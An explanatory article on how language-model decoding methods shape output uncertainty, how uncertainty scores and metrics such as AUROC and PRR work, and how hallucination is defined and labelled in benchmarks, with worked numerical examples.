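# Decoding methods, uncertainty and hallucination rates in language models

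## How probabilities become text, and how uncertainty is measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. A separate rule, the decoding method, uses these probabilities to pick the next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends. Some decoding methods always pick the most probable piece. Others pick at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities or an altered version of them.

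Making a language model's output less random does not always make it more accurate. Many people who build on these models turn the randomness down when they want facts. This is reasonable, because a random draw will sometimes pick a bad word, and the rest of the answer then has to continue from it. But the most probable continuation may also be false, and then removing the randomness produces the same falsehood every time. Three questions need to be kept separate: how decoding changes the uncertainty of the output, how it changes the rate of hallucination (roughly, of false or unsupported statements), and whether uncertain answers are more likely to be hallucinated.

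Users of some commercial models can no longer control the decoding. According to OpenRouter, which relays requests to many companies' models, the usual randomness settings have no effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* tried to lower the randomness of a small GPT-5 model and got an error message that only the default value was allowed. Braintrust, which makes a prompt editor for developers, advises sending the setting to GPT-5.1 and later models only when their step-by-step reasoning is off. Users still control the decoding of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and much of the research uses these models.

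### From tokens to probabilities

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put the typical token at three or four characters. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often tens of thousands of them, and at each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every one. A function called the softmax turns the logits $u_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

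$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's own probabilities. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most probable tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly. This is equivalent to raising each of the model's probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares every probability before rescaling. As $T$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top token, and at very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely.

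The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $L$ tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

### Decoding methods

One approach is to look for the most probable answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different strings of 20 tokens, which is too many to check, so in practice people use approximations.

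Greedy search needs the least computation of the decoding methods. It picks the most probable token at each step and never goes back, so it can miss a more probable answer. Suppose an answer can start with token A (probability 0.5) or token B (0.4), and the most probable next token has a probability of 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy search picks A and produces an answer with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, although the answer that starts with B has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

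Beam search would have found it, because it keeps several partial answers at once. With a beam width of 2, it extends each of two partial answers by every possible next token, multiplies out the probabilities and keeps the two most probable results. With a width of 1, it is the same as greedy search. Both are forms of mode-seeking decoding, named after the statistical term for the most probable item in a distribution, and each should return the same text on every run. According to *Lec 10*, Columbia University's course notes on text generation, large commercial systems do not always do so, because tiny numerical differences between runs can change a close choice between tokens and therefore the rest of the answer.

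Ancestral sampling draws each token at random using the model's probabilities, rather than searching for the most probable text. A token with a probability of 0.2 is therefore drawn about a fifth of the time. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and then draws. Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, varies the number of tokens it keeps. It sorts the tokens from most to least probable, keeps them until their total probability reaches a chosen number *p*, discards the rest, and then rescales and draws.

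Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) while trying to fix repetitive text. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model, continue a made-up news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, while ancestral sampling avoided the loop but produced nonsense. In further tests, they traced the repetition to a feedback effect in which the model assigns a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. They attributed the nonsense to the "unreliable tail" of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together are sampled too often.

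Top-k sampling also cuts off this tail, but a fixed *k* works badly at some steps. A small *k* makes the text bland when hundreds of next words would be reasonable, and a large *k* lets in bad words when only one or two would be. The size of the nucleus changes at each step, and Holtzman and colleagues report that it usually holds between one and a thousand tokens. They judged the results by how closely the text resembled human writing and by human ratings of its quality. They did not test whether the text was true, so their results don't show that a given top-p setting is good for factual work.

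Repetition has since become less of a problem. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 2 with the chat version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions. It found that the chat version repeated itself far less, even under greedy search.

### A worked example

Suppose that at some step there are only five possible tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, its entropy, is

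$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token is certain. For five tokens, its maximum is 1.61 nats, reached when all are equally likely. Here it is about 1.33 nats.

At this step, top-p at 0.8 keeps three tokens, because the first two probabilities add up to only 0.7 and the third brings the total to 0.85. It then divides each of the three by 0.85 to get the new probabilities. Temperature 0.5 instead squares all five probabilities and divides each square by their sum, 0.325.

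| Decoding rule | Probabilities after the rule | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.33 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.34, 0.21, 0.19, 0.15, 0.11 | 1.54 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.59, 0.24, 0.18, 0, 0 | 0.96 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.77, 0.12, 0.07, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.71, 0.29, 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 |
| Greedy search | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row. Its own probabilities have an entropy of 1.33 nats regardless of the decoding rule, and this entropy is the model uncertainty. The last column shows the decoding-induced uncertainty, which is how much the output will vary if someone runs the same prompt through the model repeatedly. This depends on the decoding rule. Someone who ran greedy search a hundred times would see the same token every time and might well conclude that its probability was close to 1, when the model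 had given it a probability of 0.5.

A study of uncertainty therefore has to state whether it measured the probabilities before or after the decoding rule was applied. Lowering the temperature always lowers the entropy of the rescaled probabilities (unless they were all equal to begin with), so a report that "uncertainty fell" at a lower temperature may reflect only the rescaling. Decoding also changes the probability of a single token. The negative logarithm of the top token's probability is 0.69 if the software records it before the decoding rule applies, but 0.53 after top-p at 0.8, 0.26 after temperature 0.5, and zero after greedy search. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) starts from the premise that decoding methods alter the distribution behind the output, so they can also alter any uncertainty score computed from it.

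Uncertainty can differ a lot between versions of a model even when the decoding method is the same. Shi and colleagues sampled from the full distributions of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on a set of grade-school math problems. The average entropy was 1.05 for the base model and 0.27 for the chat model. On news text the gap was wider, at 2.37 and 0.52. They point out that the choice of decoding method can make less difference when a model's probabilities are this concentrated.

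Model uncertainty is cleanly separate from decoding at a single step, but less so over a long answer. Each token that the decoding method picks becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next probabilities. After ten tokens, a greedy answer and a sampled answer will usually be different texts, and the model's uncertainty about the eleventh token will differ as well. So decoding can change the model uncertainty that a researcher records, even if the software records the probabilities before applying any decoding rule.

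### Scoring a whole answer

Researchers usually want one number for the whole answer, and there are many ways to get it. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, list nearly thirty. The simplest uses the sequence log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer:

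$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

With the sign flipped, a higher number means more uncertainty. Researchers call this score maximum sequence probability (MSP), a confusing name because the answer need not be the most probable one. Hashimoto and colleagues use the negative log-probability, and Vashurin and colleagues use 1 minus the probability. Both always rank answers in the same order, so the choice doesn't matter for most purposes.

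Longer answers get higher scores even when the model is equally sure of each token. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a score of 1.05, and a hundred such tokens give 10.5. Many studies correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens. Farquhar and colleagues do so, but concede that the practice has little theoretical justification. It can also remove useful information, because long answers are less reliable on some tasks. For example, if the right answer to a trivia question is usually a word or two, a long reply is itself a sign that the model may be wrong.

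Mean token entropy takes the entropy at every step and averages it over the answer:

$$\text{MTE} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\log P(v \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Unlike the log-probability, MTE also takes into account the tokens that the decoding method did not choose. In the five-token example, drawing the unlikely last token would add 3.00 to the negative log-probability and drawing the first would add only 0.69, while the entropy is 1.33 in both cases.

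Ideally, we would measure a model's uncertainty by the entropy over all possible answers, but there are too many answers to compute it. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, use the chain rule of entropy to estimate it by sampling some answers and averaging the token entropies along each. The MTE of one sampled answer is therefore a rough per-token estimate of the model's uncertainty over all answers. This works only if the answers are sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities. MTE along a greedy answer is still a usable score, but it describes the model's uncertainty along that one path.

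Neither score can tell a doubt about facts from a doubt about wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. The procedure is to sample several answers to the same question, sort them into groups that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, that is, if in the context of the question each one implies that the other is true. A smaller language model makes this judgment. The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers $s$ that express it:

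$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The ordinary entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", both entropies would be 0.94 because no answers would be grouped together.

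The result depends on the grouping. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand, the entailment model was right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 95% on another. Whether two answers mean the same thing is also partly a judgment call. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched, which some answers gave as a year and others as a full date. The method put these in separate groups, so it measured uncertainty where a human reader would probably have seen none.

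Farquhar and colleagues also use a discrete version of semantic entropy, which counts answers and needs no access to the model's probabilities. If seven of ten samples mean one thing, two mean another and one means a third, this entropy is 0.80. Greedy search would return ten identical answers, and so an entropy of zero, for any model on any question. The score therefore depends on the sampling settings, which vary between studies. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5, where the samples were varied enough to be informative without becoming too inaccurate. Farquhar and colleagues computed the score from samples drawn at temperature 1, with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50, and tested how well it predicted the accuracy of a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1.

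### Testing an uncertainty score: AUROC and PRR

A good uncertainty score should be higher for bad answers than for good ones. The most common measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect uncertainty score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

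If two hallucinated answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one. The hallucinated answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC does not measure how often the model hallucinates. With ten copies of each correct answer, the share of hallucinated answers would drop from 40% to about 6%, but the AUROC would still be 0.83. Similarly, a change of decoding method could make hallucinations much rarer but leave them just as hard to detect.

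To compute AUROC, researchers must label every answer right or wrong, which is awkward for a mediocre summary or translation, so they have to pick a cutoff. Kuhn and colleagues, for instance, counted an answer as correct if its word-overlap score against a reference answer was above 0.3. Vashurin and colleagues object that such cutoffs have been quite arbitrary and make results from different papers impossible to compare.

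They prefer the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, which works with graded quality. The idea is to reject the most uncertain outputs one after another and watch how the average quality of the rest changes. If the score is any good, the average should rise. The PRR compares the area under this curve with the area for random rejection and the area for a perfect ranking, which would always reject the worst remaining output:

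$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means a ranking no better than chance. A negative value means the score is higher for good outputs than for bad ones.

For example, four summaries might have quality scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.6. The uncertainty score is correctly highest for the worst summary, but wrongly higher for the 0.8 summary than for the 0.4 one. Rejecting the most uncertain summaries first changes the average quality of the rest from 0.6 to 0.73, 0.70 and finally 1.0. A perfect ranking would give 0.6, 0.73, 0.90 and 1.0, and random rejection would stay at 0.6 on average. With the mean of the four values as an approximation of the area, the PRR is (0.758 − 0.6) / (0.808 − 0.6), or 0.76.

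PRR values from different papers are not always comparable either. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses the formula above. *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on when an AI agent should hand a decision to a larger model, stops the curve once half of the outputs have been rejected, because rejecting nearly everything can inflate the quality of what is left. In the example with four summaries, this would lower the PRR from 0.76 to 0.54 with no change in the uncertainty score. Hashimoto and colleagues print a formula without the random baseline, which would give 0.94 for the same example. But their tables contain many negative values, which a ratio of two positive areas cannot produce, so they presumably subtracted the baseline in their calculations. They also multiply by 100, so a PRR of 0.76 would appear as 76.

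## How hallucination is defined and labelled in benchmarks

Researchers define hallucination in different ways and use different procedures to find it, so two studies can report very different rates for the same model, and even for the same set of answers.

### Definitions

Hallucination has two common definitions. One is a statement that the source text does not support, which is a failure of faithfulness. The source might be an article that the model has to summarize or a passage that it has to use in a conversation. The other definition is a statement that is false about the world, which is a failure of factuality.

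Suppose a newspaper article misprints the opening year of the Sydney Harbour Bridge as 1923, and a model's summary of the article gives the correct year, 1932. The summary contains a hallucination if the term means content that is unfaithful to the source, but not if it means content that is factually false. A summary that repeated the misprint would contain a hallucination only under the second definition.

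An older distinction comes from research on summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents the source, and extrinsic if it adds something the source does not support. The year 1932 is an intrinsic hallucination here because it contradicts the article. If the article gave no date, the same year would be extrinsic. Extrinsic hallucinations can be true, but more than 90% of them were wrong in their study of one-sentence news summaries.

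*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a third definition, under which an output is hallucinated if neither the documents in the prompt nor the knowledge the model picked up in training supports it. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data or makes an arithmetic mistake is then not hallucinating, although a measure of factuality would count both errors. Fan and colleagues concede that their definition is hard to apply directly, and they rely on citations instead.

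### Labelling procedures

The most direct way to label hallucinations is to have people read the responses. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues took this approach in BEGIN (2022), a benchmark of replies that dialogue systems wrote from a background passage. Annotators marked whether the passage supported each reply and used a separate label for replies too generic to make a real claim. For FaithDial (2022), Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues started from conversations in which one person had answered another using Wikipedia passages. Annotators found the replies that went beyond the passage and rewrote them.

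Both benchmarks test only faithfulness to the passage, so they miss errors in the passage itself and penalize replies that add true information. Human labels apply only to the replies that people read, so when a different decoding method produces different replies, those need new labels.

HaluEval (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of the labelling work by producing false answers on purpose. For most of the benchmark, ChatGPT was given a question and its correct answer, wrote plausible wrong answers, and picked the most convincing one. These deliberate errors may not closely resemble the mistakes a model makes when trying to answer correctly. The number of false answers in this part was also set in advance, so it can be used to test a detector but not to measure how often a model hallucinates in normal use.

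A third option is to compare each answer with a reference answer. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, comes with such references, and many studies score the match with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that researchers originally developed for summaries. If an answer has $m$ words, the reference has $n$, and the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order has length $\text{LCS}$, then

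$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}}{m + n}$$

The usual rule, used by Kuhn and colleagues, labels every answer that scores 0.3 or lower as hallucinated. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how this fails. For a question about when Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference is "1813". A model replied with a correct 12-word sentence ending in that year. Only one word matches, so the answer scores 2/13, or 0.15, and is labelled hallucinated. Another question asks for the number of episodes in a television season. The reference is "24 episodes", and the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 2/4, or 0.5, so the rule labels it correct. When the reference is a single word, any answer of six words or more fails, however accurate it is.

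Reference matching also works poorly for long answers, which can contain dozens of separate claims. FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a generated biography into single-fact statements, checks each one against Wikipedia, and reports the share that is supported. This share does not penalize omissions, so a short, vague biography can get a high score. A true statement that is missing from Wikipedia counts against the model.

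A later tool, SAFE, searches Google for evidence instead. Fan and colleagues object that it uses only the short snippets on the results page. It may therefore reject a true claim because the supporting passage is deep inside a document, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

Finally, a language model can act as the judge. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024), a benchmark of short factual questions, has a model compare each answer with the reference and label it correct, incorrect or not attempted. This handles the Austen example easily, but the judge can make mistakes, and so can the people who wrote the references. Fan and colleagues cite an estimated error rate of about 3% for SimpleQA, on which GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1%. When scores are this high, errors in the benchmark could account for much of the difference between top models. Some experiments avoid the problem by generating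 the source documents from known facts, so that a program can check the answers.

### How HalluHard labels a conversation

HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, combines claim splitting with a model judge. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers from the model under test. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

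For the three subjects other than programming, the labelling works as follows:

1. A model extracts the claims that come with a citation, and the researchers sample up to five from each answer.
2. For each claim, the judge runs up to five rounds of web searches. It fetches the full text of promising pages, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages.
3. The judge decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it fully supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim is a hallucination.

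The second check catches errors that are easy to miss. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper is real, but the benchmark's questions are meant to have answers that do not change over time.

Under the judge's instructions for legal cases, a citation with the wrong year or page number fails the first check, so a correct statement of the law can count as a hallucination. A false statement without a citation does not count, because the extraction step skips it. Admitting uncertainty does not count either.

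Two postgraduate students checked the judge on more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The judge agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. On whether the source existed, the judge's agreement was 97.0%. This is a small test on one subject, but it suggests that roughly one in eight of the judge's decisions about whether a source supports a claim would differ from a person's.

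For programming questions, the judge reads the whole answer and flags it if it contains any invented package, import or function call. This gives the share of answers that contain a hallucination, which is hard to compare with the share of claims that are false. If each claim in an answer had an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with 20 claims would have a 64% chance of containing at least one false claim.

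HalluHard's overall scores average rates per claim with rates per answer. Without web search, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall hallucination rate of 60.0%, the mean of 44.8%, 84.0% and 85.6% of claims in the first three subjects and 25.7% of answers in programming. Web search lowered the overall rate to 30.2%. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of claims still went beyond what the source supported.

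### Denominators and declined answers

The hallucination rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 20% of all questions, 29% of the 70 it attempted, or 40% of the 50 it did not answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. The page for the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partly right and declined answers. The rate is meant to show how often a model guesses when it should have admitted that it did not know.

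The leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. The lowest rate is 4%, for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must have answered about 12% of all questions wrong. That is about 57% of the questions it did not get right. Someone who mistook the 57% for the share of all questions answered wrong would overestimate the model's error rate almost fivefold.

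A model can score worse on this measure by learning more. If the model in the example learned the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it would still give 20 wrong answers, but its rate would rise from 40% to 67%. If it instead declined 20 of the questions it had answered correctly, it would have 30 right, 20 wrong and 50 declined, and its rate would fall to 29%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, share of all | Wrong, share of attempted | Wrong, share of not right |
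|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| Example, after learning 20 answers | 70 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 22% | 67% |
| Example, after declining 20 it knew | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2 | 23.8 | 9.0 | 24% | 25% | 73% |

The last row shows how far apart the three rates can be for a real model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the older set of questions, with an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The other numbers in the row follow from these three. The previous model, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it gave wrong answers to 22.0% of all questions. The hallucination rate therefore rose by nine percentage points, while the share of questions answered wrongly rose by less than two.

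In other cases a lower rate is plainly an improvement. In the same month, Artificial Analysis found that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the newer and harder set of questions, so it does not show that the problem has since gotten worse.

Scoring rules can also encourage guessing. If only accuracy counts, a model should attempt every question, since a guess can raise its score but not lower it. The net score instead subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

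Studies of decoding also need to report declined answers. If one decoding method makes a model decline more often than another, which method appears to hallucinate less could depend on whether the denominator of the hallucination rate includes declined answers.

### How much the labels change the results

Janiak and colleagues measured how much the labelling method matters. They had two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer questions from TriviaQA and two similar sets, NQ-Open and SQuAD. They then labelled the same answers once with the ROUGE-L rule at a threshold of 0.3 and once with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as a judge that saw the reference answers.

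To find out which labels were better, three people independently assessed 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. They agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

| Labels compared with human labels | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L, cutoff 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

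Precision is the share of flagged answers that people also considered hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the method flagged. The ratios are consistent with 70 hallucinated answers among the 200, of which each method flagged 67. The judge flagged 91 answers in total and ROUGE flagged 167, so the judge labelled about 24 acceptable answers as hallucinations and ROUGE about 100.

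The gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample of answers, because Janiak and colleagues chose many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The result also comes from only one model and one set of questions. Still, the judge's labels are clearly closer to human ones, though far from perfect.

The labelling method had a large effect on the apparent hallucination rate. When Mistral's prompt contained no example answers, ROUGE labelled 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers correct, while the judge labelled 39.0% of the same answers correct. The hallucination rate was therefore 92% according to ROUGE and 61% according to the judge. On TriviaQA, the rates were 71% and 35% respectively.

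Janiak and colleagues then tested six hallucination detectors against both sets of labels. Perplexity ranks answers in the same order as the average negative log-probability per token. Length-normalized entropy and semantic entropy use ten answers sampled at temperature 1. The other three use the model's internal activations. EigenScore compares activations across several answers, while eRank and LogDet measure how spread out they are within a single answer. The table gives the mean AUROC over the three sets of questions.

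| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

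With Mistral, every detector did worse on average under the judge's labels than under ROUGE labels. With Llama, the results were mixed, and the first three detectors improved slightly or moderately. The ranking of the detectors also changed: under ROUGE labels, eRank was best for Llama and EigenScore for Mistral, but under the judge's labels semantic entropy was best for both. One reason is that ROUGE and several of the detectors are strongly affected by answer length.

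The paper's most striking result is a 45.9% drop in AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584, for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open. Janiak and colleagues calculated this percentage by dividing the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%. The detector went from fairly good to not much better than guessing, although the answers and uncertainty scores stayed the same.

Putting five example answers in the prompt narrowed the gap, probably because it made the answers shorter and closer in format to the references. With the examples, the mean AUROC of perplexity was 0.78 under both sets of labels for Llama, but for Mistral it still fell from 0.777 to 0.635. Replacing ROUGE with another automatic measure would not have solved the problem. Janiak and colleagues compared five automatic measures with the judge's labels, including some that use language models to compare meanings,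 and ROUGE came closest by AUROC when the prompt had no examples.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested detectors on answers based on retrieved documents and found that noisy labels hurt detection in that setting too.

The judge's labels have a weakness unrelated to ROUGE, because Janiak and colleagues counted refusals to answer as hallucinations. In the previous section's example of 50 right, 20 wrong and 30 declined answers, this would give a hallucination rate of 50%, higher than the other three rates there. With example answers in its prompt, Llama declined 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions. Its hallucination rate on that set was 82% by the judge's labels, and refusals accounted for about 22 percentage points of that.

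## What probability theory implies about the link

A model's uncertainty alone isn't enough to work out its hallucination rate, even with perfect labels. A few small calculations show why, and also show that changing the decoding method can raise the rate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### Entropy and unsupported tokens

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, consider models that describe a source, such as a picture or a table, so hallucination here means a failure of faithfulness. At each step, some tokens in the vocabulary would add something that the source does not support. If the decoding method is ancestral sampling, the chance of hallucinating at that step is the total probability of this set of tokens, $\mathcal{V}_h$:

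$$h = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}_h} p(v)$$

The entropy of the step splits along the same line:

$$H = -\sum_{v \notin \mathcal{V}_h} p(v)\ln p(v) \; - \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}_h} p(v)\ln p(v)$$

The first sum comes from the supported tokens and is large when there are many good ways to continue, while the second comes from the unsupported tokens. Xiao and Wang note that higher entropy therefore need not come with a higher chance of hallucinating. For example, if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats whether both are right, one is wrong or both are wrong.

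| Probabilities | Chance of hallucinating | Entropy from supported tokens | Entropy from unsupported tokens | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 right, 0.5 right | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 right, 0.5 wrong | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 right, 0.1 wrong | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 right, 0.9 wrong | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing how much entropy the unsupported tokens contribute would not be enough to determine the chance of hallucinating either. Xiao and Wang point out that this entropy must be near zero if the chance of hallucinating is near zero. But it is also zero when a model gives a wrong token a probability of 1, as the last row shows.

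Low entropy does narrow things down. The top token's probability is always at least $e^{-H}$, so at an entropy of 0.1 nats it is at least 0.90. The chance of hallucinating is then below 10% if the source supports the top token and above 90% if it doesn't. Which case is more common depends on the model and the task, and only measurement can settle it. (In Xiao and Wang's own tests, hallucination was more common at high entropy.)

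Researchers separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which is about the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. To estimate them, they train several copies of a model. The average entropy of the copies' predictions is the aleatoric part. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total, and the difference is the epistemic part. If three copies each give three tokens a probability of one third, the total is 1.10 nats, all of it aleatoric. If each copy is 98% sure of a different token, the averaged prediction and the total stay the same, but 0.99 nats of the total are epistemic. Disagreement between copies seems a better sign of missing knowledge, because every copy could be equally undecided between synonyms.

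### How decoding changes the rate

The formula for $h$ assumes ancestral sampling, but other decoding methods change the probabilities before a token is chosen. In the earlier five-token example, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. Suppose that only the token at 0.2 is wrong. Greedy search never picks it, and temperature 0.5 lowers its chance to 0.12. But top-p at 0.8 raises its chance to 0.24, because the token stays in the nucleus and its probability is scaled up. If only the top token is wrong, all three methods raise the chance of picking it, from 0.5 to 0.59 under top-p, 0.77 at temperature 0.5 and 1 under greedy search.

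Removing decoding-induced uncertainty can also leave the hallucination rate over many questions unchanged. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, making a single choice for each. On 60 easy questions, the right answer has a probability of 0.8 and one wrong answer has 0.2. On the other 40, which are hard, the right answer has 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.7. Greedy search gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, for 40 errors. Sampling makes an average of 60 × 0.2 = 12 errors on the easy questions and 40 × 0.7 = 28 on the hard ones, so the expected hallucination rate is 40% with either method. The decoding-induced uncertainty averages 0.54 nats per question under sampling and is zero under greedy search.

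In general, if $q_i$ is the probability of the right answer to question $i$, then

$$\text{errors}_{\text{sampling}} - \text{errors}_{\text{greedy}} = \sum_{\text{top answer right}} (1 - q_i) \; - \sum_{\text{top answer wrong}} q_i$$

Sampling loses some questions that greedy search would get right, and wins some that greedy search would get wrong. The two happen to cancel in this example, but they don't have to:

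| Hard questions | Greedy errors | Sampling errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer 0.1, one wrong answer 0.9 | 40 | 48 |
| Right answer 0.3, one wrong answer 0.7 | 40 | 40 |
| Right answer 0.45, one wrong answer 0.55 | 40 | 34 |
| Right answer 0.3, three wrong answers at 0.23 each | 0 | 40 |

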